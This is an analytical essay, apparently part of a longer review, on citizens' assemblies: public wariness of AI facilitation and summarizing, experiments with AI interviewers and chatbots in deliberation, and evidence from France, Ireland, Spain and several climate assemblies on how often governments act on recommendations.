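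These effects add up. The table applies the published estimates to three imaginary people. The wary person is one standard deviation above average on perceived risks and one below on both perceived benefits and the tendency to see AI as humanlike. The enthusiast has the opposite scores.

| | Change in interest when AI does the task (1–7 scale) |
|---|---|
| Wary person | −0.72 |
| Average person | −0.30 |
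| Enthusiast | +0.12 |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch worry that AI would therefore create a new "deliberative divide", with sceptics choosing not to take part. Suppose half the public is wary of AI and only this half is put off. To produce the overall fall from about 47% to 40%, interest among the wary would have to drop to 33%. They would then make up 41% of the people willing to take part, instead of 50%.

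A shortfall of nine points could matter a good deal to outsiders. In the Irish experiment on membership, reported in *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs*, over-representing the respondent's opponents by five points halved the benefit of holding an assembly. Those respondents, though, knew that the extra members disagreed with them about the assembly's question. Losing people who are wary of AI would directly bias an assembly on automation, but it would bias one on assisted dying only if opinions on the two subjects are related.

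The usual quotas do not cover attitudes to AI, but organisers could ask volunteers about AI and add a quota based on their answers. The assembly would then have the right number of sceptics, though sceptics who volunteer would probably be milder than those who do not.

It is uncertain how many people would actually stay away. Nearly half of the German respondents were interested in deliberating with human help, but far fewer people accept real invitations. A real invitation might also mention the software in a single line that few people notice. But people undecided about giving up several weekends may need only a small reason to decline. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest observing how people respond to actual invitations, which would answer this better than another survey.

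### Surveys in other countries

Nobody appears to have repeated the German experiment elsewhere, and the closest surveys cover other uses of AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) studied political outreach in the United States and Britain. Its 1,800 British respondents rated AI's risks at 5.1 out of 7 on average, so many of them would probably be wary of AI in an assembly too.

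For another comparison, *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in 28 markets in which 36% of people were comfortable with news made mostly by humans with some help from AI, but only 19% with news made mostly by AI under human oversight. People were less comfortable still when the news was political.

People seem to object less to AI that assists than to AI that decides. In September 2025 the Finnish innovation fund Sitra held a national online discussion about AI in public services. According to Sitra's *Key findings from the analysis of the Voxit discussion*, participants wanted humans to keep the final say in critical services and expected openness about how AI is used. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes a study in which people were more willing to give AI some weight on technical questions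 but still preferred to defer to experts. The German results fit this pattern less well, because respondents were wary of a summarizer even though it only assists.

### Accepting defeat after hearing from others

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help people accept decisions they had voted against. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for 45 minutes about their life, work and views on three policy topics. A language model then read the transcript, predicted how strongly the participant would support a proposal and picked out relevant experiences.

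The second part displays each interviewee as a cartoon figure on a chart. The figure's horizontal position shows the person's predicted support, and its height shows how relevant their experience is. Users have to open three profiles, one each from people with low, medium and high predicted support, where they can read those people's accounts of their experiences and hear them in their own voices. The predictions matched interviewees' stated positions 82% of the time.

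The researchers recruited 181 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants voted on raising the minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring, and giving priority to domestic applicants. The researchers then showed each participant three decisions, all invented to go against that person's votes.

| | Saw the display | Saw only the vote and the decision |
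|---|---|---|
| Had the AI interview | 42 people | 48 people |
| No interview | 44 people | 47 people |

Among people who had no interview, the display raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the decision was made by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, although this result is less certain. Support for the policies hardly changed, so these increases did not come from persuading people to support the winning side.

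The gain in trust was much smaller for people who had gone through the whole process, including an interview. For them, the effect of the display was 0.53 lower, which leaves a gain of 0.18. A gain that small probably can't be distinguished from zero with groups of this size. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had given an interview felt more invested and so were more resentful when they lost. The interview did make people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations. But the researchers recruited the people without interviews separately, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

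Trust therefore rose most among people who heard others' stories without telling their own. In that respect they were more like outsiders reading about an assembly than like its members, although they could vote.

The display was also compared with a weak alternative, since people who did not see it learned that they had lost and got almost no explanation. In later interviews, some of them called the process a "black box" or doubted that the other participants existed. Almost any account of other people's reasons might have raised their trust. The experiment also had no group in which human interviewers collected the recordings, which would have been possible but more expensive. It therefore shows that hearing from other participants can help losers accept a decision and that AI can supply the material cheaply, but not that people trust a process more because AI is involved.

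To make the display match the invented decisions, the researchers chose profiles so that average predicted support favoured the outcome each participant opposed. One participant suspected that the percentages were fake, but decided the profiles must be genuine after hearing their own voice among them. The profiles did come from real people, but the selection misrepresented the balance of opinion. This was a reasonable method for an experiment on losing. More troublingly, it also shows that perceived legitimacy can rise when normative legitimacy has not, and a dishonest organiser could use the same method.

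The sample leaves out the people Jungherr and Rauchfleisch worry about. Participants were paid $10 an hour, and had to set aside an hour and agree to share their recordings with strangers. Anyone who disliked the idea of talking to an AI interviewer could choose another study.

### The Finnish student experiment

The randomized experiment that Finnish researchers ran in spring 2026 should provide better evidence, because its participants actually deliberated. At the event, called Student Compass, students at the University of Turku discussed how the university should regulate AI in their studies. Kulha, Leino and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* that 470 students took part in 86 groups. Each group met online for about two hours with a trained human facilitator, put questions to experts or an AI agent, and wrote three recommendations.

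Jäske and colleagues describe a design in which groups used AI for learning, for combining members' views, for both or for neither. The researchers measured knowledge, attitudes, trust, and opinions of the discussion and the recommendations.

Kulha and colleagues do not appear to have published any results on the effect of AI. They say these will come later, and their report gives only averages for all the groups together. On a scale from 0 to 10, students gave average ratings of 9.0 for having enough opportunity to express their opinion, 9.4 for the facilitator's impartiality and 8.4 for the fairness of drafting the recommendations.

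These averages cannot show whether AI helped. If half the groups had used AI and rated their opportunity to speak at 8.5, and the other half had rated it at 9.5, the overall average would still be 9.0. In one student's opinion, the facilitator and the AI tool helped the group reach conclusions everyone could stand behind, according to the University of Turku's *Nearly 700 students expressed interest in the Student Compass study*.

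How the students were recruited also matters. The university invited all of its roughly 16,000 degree students, and 680 volunteered. Students of science and technology made up 37% of the volunteers but 29% of the student body, while the school of economics was under-represented. The organisers tried to balance the faculties but accepted every Finnish-speaking student who volunteered in the first round. Of those who took part, 82% said they were interested in the topic and 89% mentioned the €80 payment. Payment may help recruit people with no interest in AI, but an event about AI will still attract many who like using it.

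A citizens' assembly in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia has tried something similar with a less specialised group. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes how members could at any time ask a chatbot about the information experts had given them. Researchers surveyed the members before, during and after the assembly. The study's summary gives no results, but it will be useful to know how many members chose not to use the chatbot at all.

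### Why expectations and experience seem to conflict

Germans expect AI to make deliberation worse, yet people who have used it often rate it favorably. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those written by human mediators. *Beyond Moderation* found that participants preferred discussions in which AI drafted consensus statements and suggested what to discuss next. This preference was strongest among those who started with the most extreme views.

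Not every experiment has been so favourable, however. The table compares five of them, including the Finnish Citizens' Parliament, whose software follows simple rules.

| Study | Who judged | Compared with | Verdict on AI or software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jungherr and Rauchfleisch | The public, from a description | Human moderators they had to imagine | Worse |
| Finnish Citizens' Parliament | Participants | Trained human moderators | Worse |
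| Habermas Machine | Participants | Statements by lay mediators | Better |
| Charity discussions with Gemini | Participants | No facilitator | Better |
| ArgumentBot, second experiment | Participants | No moderator | Slightly worse |

Differences in what AI was compared with explain much of the conflict. The Germans presumably imagined a competent human facilitator. Finnish participants who were assigned one were more satisfied than those who got software, which matches what the Germans expected. AI did better when compared with amateur facilitators or none, except for ArgumentBot, perhaps because it interrupted so often.

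Self-selection probably explains some of the rest. By the German estimates, a study that recruited only AI enthusiasts would find no penalty, even if the general public had one. But selection alone would not produce a strong preference for AI, because the hypothetical enthusiast was only 0.12 points more interested in the AI version.

**Disclosure** explains less, although people can only hold AI against a process if they know it is there. Fulay and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to an AI and still felt more heard. But they had already agreed to take part, as had the people who chatted with the labelled bot that Vuk and colleagues tested, so disclosure may still keep others away.

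Experience might change people's minds, but general familiarity with AI does not seem to be enough. In the German survey, people were less willing to take part in the AI version, and each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI use narrowed that gap by only 0.03 points. Even the heaviest users would be about 0.17 points less willing, and AI use made no difference to the quality people expected. But using a chatbot at work is very different from deliberating with one, and nobody appears to have asked the same people what they thought of AI-run deliberation before they knew they would take part and again afterwards.

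The difference in tasks also matters. The Germans were asked whether they would join a discussion, whereas participants in the Habermas Machine study compared finished texts. Someone can prefer a text written by AI and still not want to take part in a discussion run by AI. The Germans were also especially wary of AI that processes opinions, but people Fulay and colleagues interviewed after the experiment were happy for AI to collect and combine opinions, as long as it did not make the final decision. Seeing the results may have reassured them, or they may have been comfortable with AI from the beginning.

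Organisers of a real assembly could separate most of these explanations. They could split the people they invite into two random halves and send both the same invitation, except that one promises a human facilitator and the other an AI. The difference in who accepts would measure the effect on recruitment. Among people willing to accept either, organisers could then assign the facilitator at random and compare the two groups' ratings to measure the effect of experience.

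### People who only hear about the result

No study appears to have tested whether outsiders accept a recommendation less readily when AI helped to write it. The German survey comes fairly close, because people who would never attend also answered its questions about fairness and trust. Respondents' lower expectations suggest that an AI-run assembly would start at a disadvantage, but they did not know what the assembly would recommend.

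A small American study by Yan and colleagues had a more hopeful result. They built a tool called VoicesView, which summarizes what residents have told their city council and links every statement to the original comments and video. After 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle used it, the share who felt that local government heard their voice rose from 28% to 46%. The share who thought that speakers at council meetings stand up for issues they care about rose from 49% to 62%.

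Participants felt more heard afterwards, which is odd because they had only read other people's comments and the council had not listened to them any more than before. They may have realised that others were already raising their concerns, or guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The study had no control group, and its participants were volunteers already familiar with chatbots. They read individual comments rather than a recommendation that could become law. Even so, links to the original comments are still a sensible feature for any AI summary of an assembly, because they let outsiders check a claim without trusting the software.

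Researchers could easily adapt the Irish basic-income experiments to fill this gap. They would tell some respondents that people wrote the assembly's recommendation, and others that AI drafted it and the members approved it. They could tell a third group that the members rewrote the AI draft before approving it. If acceptance fell only among people who disliked the recommendation, the use of AI would mainly be another reason for them to reject it. If acceptance also fell among people who liked the recommendation, they would be objecting to the use of AI itself.

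## Whether governments act on the recommendations

A government that ignores an assembly can lose more public support than one that never held one, so it matters how often governments follow assemblies' recommendations. Published rates of adoption differ widely, even for a single assembly. Depending on who counted and when, the French government carried out 10% or 20% of its climate convention's proposals as written, and adopted 47% or 71% in some form.

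*Deliberation and Policy-Making* (Jacquet and Van der Does, 2020), a literature review, identifies three ways researchers have looked for influence. Some check whether decisions match the recommendations, some ask whether policymakers considered them, and others look for lasting changes in the political system. Most uptake rates measure the match, which is the easiest to count. But a government may adopt a proposal it had already planned, or study one carefully and reject it for a good reason.

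### One convention, several scores

In spring 2019, President Macron promised to submit the climate convention's proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to put them into effect directly. He later rejected several, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit. In *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, Courant (2021) compared the 149 proposals with the government's climate bill and executive measures, and found that the government had accepted 10% unchanged, modified 37% and rejected 53%. Members had already graded the government 3 out of 10 at their final session in February 2021.

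Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) later reported higher figures in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*. They found that the government had implemented 20% of the proposals and another 51% in modified form. Part of the difference is probably due to timing, since Courant counted before the bill became law. European Alternatives, a campaign group, counted only 15 proposals as effectively implemented in 2021, which is close to Courant's 10%.

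These scores depend most on how the modified proposals are counted. If each counts as half a success, the government scores 29% on Courant's figures and 46% on the later ones. But half is too generous for some of them. The convention wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The government lowered the limit to two and a half hours, so the ban covered only a few routes.

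Counting adopted proposals also gives each one equal weight. Suppose an assembly makes ten proposals, of which nine would each save 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and the tenth 21 million. A government that adopts only the nine smaller ones has accepted 90% of the proposals but 30% of the savings. In France, Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government favoured incentive-based proposals over regulatory ones, so the proposals it adopted were not representative of the package.

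### What would have happened anyway

Some of the French proposals were circulating before the convention met. IDDRI, a French policy institute, reports that members began by finding out which measures experts and interest groups were already debating, and often asked why the government had not carried out the most ambitious ones. Researchers therefore have to estimate what the government would have done without an assembly before crediting the assembly with a decision.

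*Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making* (Pfeffer, 2026) reports the first comparison of this kind, covering 488 recommendations from six climate assemblies. The team compared policy before and after each assembly, using more than 400 documents and 76 interviews and surveys with experts, including ministry officials. They counted a recommendation as having an impact only if the government would not have made the same decision at that time without it.

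| Assembly | Who started it | Budget | Recommendations with an impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2019–20 | Government | €4.5 million | 48 (33%) |
| Berlin, 2022 | Citizens' initiative, then the city government | €450,000 | 2 (4%) |
| Austria, 2022 | Citizens' initiative, then the government | €2 million | 1 (1%) |
| Germany, 2021 | Civil society | €1.9 million | 0 |
| Scotland, 2020–21 | Parliament, then the government | £1.4 million | 0 |
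| United Kingdom, 2020 | Parliament | £520,000 | 0 |

In total, 51 recommendations (10%) had an impact. For another 62, the evidence was too thin or contradictory to tell whether they had an impact, but counting all of them would raise the total to only 23%. Two thirds of the assemblies' recommendations were more ambitious than existing policy and only one was less ambitious, so the low total is not simply a result of the assemblies asking for too little.

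A match between a policy and a recommendation can be misleading. Berlin's city government said it had fully or partly taken up 43 of the assembly's 47 recommendations, but Pfeffer's team found that only two had changed a decision. In many of the cities and countries, governments replied officially by presenting existing or planned policies as responses to the assembly.

To separate real impact from relabelling, the researchers asked how likely each piece of evidence would be if the recommendation had mattered, and how likely if it had not. They judged this without calculating exact probabilities, but an example with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose one recommendation in ten has an impact, and a government claims to have followed 95% of those that do and 85% of those that don't. When it makes this claim, the probability that the recommendation had an impact is:

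(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.85) ≈ 0.11

The claim raises the probability only from 10% to 11%. Suppose instead that a ministry official says the assembly won an argument for them, and that officials say this about 40% of recommendations that had an impact but only 4% of those that didn't. By the same calculation, this statement would raise the probability from 10% to 53%.

One French official told the researchers that the convention had helped the environment ministry win battles it would probably have lost to the economy ministry. Another expert thought the convention had moved the debate on building over undeveloped land forward by ten years. The resulting law requires France to halve the rate of such building compared with the previous decade and to reach zero net loss of undeveloped land by 2050.

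Most impacts were less dramatic. Recommendations added something substantial to an existing plan in 29 cases and gave an existing plan more momentum in 29. They introduced a new idea in eight cases and helped break a deadlock in seven. Some did more than one of these. The researchers found none that had stopped a plan or fundamentally changed a government's position.

The French figure may be a little high. Officials in an environment ministry have reasons to give generous credit to a convention that strengthened their position. The researchers also considered impact more likely in France from the start, because the government had drafted a law from the convention's proposals. This was sensible, but it gave a resemblance between proposal and law more weight in France than elsewhere. Still, either problem seems unlikely to explain a gap between 33% and 4% or less.

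The study could also have missed slow successes, because it followed each case for only one to three years after the assembly. The same method would have missed France's law on assisted dying, which took longer to pass.

### Which proposals survive

Governments also carry out some proposals from a single process and drop others. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) traced 571 proposals from 39 processes that Spanish municipalities ran between 2007 and 2011. These were mainly participatory budgets, planning exercises, advisory councils and consultations, so the results apply only indirectly to citizens' assemblies. By 2014, the municipalities had carried out 36% of the proposals in full and about 32% in part or with changes, and had dropped the remaining 32%.

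The table shows how the estimated chance of full implementation varied with each factor, after adjustment for the others.

| If the proposal… | Chance | If it… | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had strong support from both politicians and civil servants | 46% | Lacked strong support from one or both | 17% |
| Was cheap | 49% | Was expensive | 24% |
| Had outside funding | 49% | Had none | 31% |
| Fitted existing policy | 42% | Challenged it | 26% |
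| Came from a participatory budget | 51% | Came from another kind of process | 30% |
| Came from a process with facilitators, good information and outside consultants | 45% | Came from a process with none of these | 24% |

The municipality's size, wealth and experience with participation made no detectable difference. The figure for internal support is somewhat suspect because the researchers gathered their evidence up to seven years later. Officials may have wrongly remembered supporting projects that the council had built, though they are less likely to have misremembered the cost.

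Font and colleagues call this pattern cherry-picking. Choosing among proposals can be reasonable, since a council with a limited budget ought to turn down some expensive ideas. The lower success rate of proposals that challenge existing policy is more troubling, because consulting the public was most worthwhile for those proposals. It also means an assembly can get a high uptake rate by recommending what the government already intends to do. In the climate study, 211 recommendations failed to have an impact at least partly because they added little to existing or planned policy.

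### Ireland's referendums

Ireland's assemblies have the strongest reputation for changing the law. In 2013, a convention of 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended legalising same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a referendum two years later. In 2017, a citizens' assembly without politicians recommended replacing the country's constitutional near-ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed to repeal it in 2018.

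According to Pfeffer, Irish politicians widely accepted that both laws needed to change but feared a backlash from voters, and an assembly let them share the responsibility. By the climate study's standard, the assemblies would probably count as breaking a deadlock or speeding up a change rather than introducing a new idea.

Ireland's questions were also easier to act on because voters could settle marriage and abortion with a yes or a no, whereas the French climate convention produced 149 measures, many with their own opponents. Ireland also has to hold a referendum to amend its constitution, so politicians did not have to make the final decision.

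Courant concludes that governments should commit to a referendum from the start, as Canadian provinces did. Courant also cites studies suggesting that French voters would have approved almost all of the climate convention's proposals. A firm commitment would have made it harder for Macron to drop the referendum on adding biodiversity to the constitution, the only one he still seemed willing to hold. But support can fall during a campaign, and the organisers of a referendum set its terms. In British Columbia, 58% of voters backed the electoral system proposed by the first citizens' assembly in a 2005 referendum, short of the 60% the province required.

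Irish governments have also kept control over what reaches the ballot. The convention that recommended same-sex marriage also recommended lowering the voting age to 16, and the government promised a referendum on this but never held it. In March 2024, voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that originated in a later assembly on gender equality. The government had changed the assembly's wording, so the defeat is weak evidence of whether voters would have accepted the original.

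### Sponsors and duties to respond

Pfeffer's team attributes the French climate convention's impact mainly to Macron, who gave it an unusually strong mandate and told the government to draft a law from its proposals. None of the other five assemblies had a comparable sponsor. Civil society groups ran the German one. The British parliament held its assembly without much interest from the government, and some members of the Scottish government felt that their own parliament had imposed one on them. In Austria, the Conservatives came to see the assembly as a project of their Green coalition partners and called it unrepresentative.

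This explanation is plausible, but it is based on the study's only clear success. France also spent the most, gave members lawyers to help with drafting, and had a government under pressure from the yellow vest movement, whose protests against a fuel tax had turned violent. Any of these could have mattered as much as the president's backing. Even in France, a strong sponsor could not protect every proposal. One official said the government weakened or dropped proposals depending on how fierce the resistance was.

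Good design and timing are not enough to make governments act on an assembly's recommendations. Scotland's assembly had a sophisticated design, and organisers timed the German one to influence the talks on forming a new government, but neither assembly changed any decisions.

Other reviews also stress political backing. *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 articles on climate and energy and studied cases in Belgium, Ireland and Sweden. It recommends political commitment, strong links to decision-making and better communication. Ecologic Institute's *Lessons learned from Citizens Assemblies in Member States* (2021) adds that assemblies need to make concrete recommendations and have enough time to write them. Two of the three countries it covers, France and the United Kingdom, are also in the climate study, so its agreement about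 political backing is not independent confirmation.

More optimistic summaries tend to report what assemblies can achieve, not how often they achieve it. *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, which the advocacy organisation People Powered compiled from 66 studies, lists bypassing deadlock among the benefits. Each of its findings rests on at least three studies, which is enough to show that assemblies sometimes do this. The figure of seven recommendations out of 488 is a better guide to how often they do, at least on climate.

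An assembly could also pressure a reluctant government by winning over the public. Pfeffer and two colleagues tested this in three American survey experiments and one German one, in which different groups endorsed a carbon tax. When the tax would cost households about $50 a month, endorsements from a mini-public, an environmental organisation and the government each raised support. Endorsements from scientists had the largest effect. A minister who only wants a persuasive endorsement of an unpopular policy therefore has cheaper options than an assembly.

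Requiring governments to respond may not be enough to show whether an assembly changed policy. In Berlin, the minister responsible promised to "comply or explain", and the resulting reply claimed 43 successes. A stricter duty would make the government state what it had already planned before the assembly and what it changed afterwards. This would make vague replies easier to expose, although the government could still reject the recommendations.

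Permanent assemblies are meant to depend less on one politician's enthusiasm. According to the OECD's *Innovative public participation*, the number of institutionalised deliberative processes rose from 22 in 2020 to 41 in 2023, most of them local or regional. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent citizens' council chooses topics for assemblies, and the regional parliament must debate their recommendations and justify any it rejects. Carnegie UK has drawn up four models for British legislatures, including one in which a large enough public petition triggers a mini-public.

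Making an assembly permanent makes it harder to abolish but does not necessarily make governments more likely to follow its recommendations. Pfeffer suggests going further by giving mini-publics the power to delay or veto laws or put subjects on the agenda, but also cites research that found no "magic bullet" in institutionalisation. Binding powers would raise uptake almost by definition, but they would also make it much harder to avoid Lafont's objection that outsiders have no reason to obey such a body.

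### What AI could change

The Spanish processes and the six climate assemblies all ended before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. They offer only indirect evidence of how AI might affect whether governments act on recommendations, because none of them was a test of its effect.

If AI shortened the work of combining notes and drafting proposals, an assembly could report while ministers were still writing a bill, though this is conjecture. Members would still need time to learn and argue, and the German assembly suggests that good timing achieves little without a sponsor.

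We also don't know whether cheaper assemblies would be easier to ignore. The answer depends on why the better-resourced Spanish processes had more success. If facilitators and good information led to better proposals, AI that supplied them cheaply should help. But perhaps the councils that paid for them had already decided to listen. In that case, a council could buy the same features cheaply from a software company without being any more willing to act on the recommendations. The climate assemblies' budgets don't settle the question, since Austria spent more than four times as much on its assembly as Berlin did, and Austria's changed one fewer decision.

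AI might do more for uptake before members vote, by improving their proposals. Members could use a model with access to current laws and plans to check whether the government is already doing what they are about to recommend. AI could also help with legal drafting, as lawyers did in France, where Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government was more responsive to detailed proposals. Nobody has shown that AI would increase uptake in this way. Members of the Finnish energy assembly complained that ChatGPT had made their questions too general, which suggests the opposite effect.

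AI could help outsiders check official replies, but this is untested. Testing it would be fairly easy. Pfeffer's team recorded a verdict and an explanation for every recommendation, so a researcher could give a language model the same policy documents and see whether it identified the existing policies that governments had relabelled. The model would probably be worse at judging what caused a policy, since the best evidence for that often came from interviews. Governments could also use language models to quickly write a plausible reply to every recommendation.

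Cherry-picking by governments is well documented, but the idea that AI summaries make it easier is conjecture. Suppose a ministry receives 10,000 comments and only 200 of them, or 2%, favour the measure it wants. The ministry could still search for those 200 and quote them. If it published the full record, a critic could run the same search and find out how few there were.

Taiwan has acted after a deliberation moderated by software. In March 2024, its digital ministry convened about 450 people on the Stanford platform to discuss how to deal with online scams and false information. That July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires large online platforms to verify advertisers. The sequence is encouraging, but scam advertisements were already a political problem, so parliament might have passed a similar law anyway. The Stanford platform mainly manages the discussion, so the case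 is weak evidence about recommendations that a language model helped to write.

The Finnish energy assembly of 2025 would be a better test, because ChatGPT helped to draft its final text. Researchers could trace each recommendation through later government decisions and interview the officials who handled it. They could also compare the final wording with members' own notes to identify the proposals that ChatGPT had made vaguer, then check whether the government found those easiest to claim as its own.
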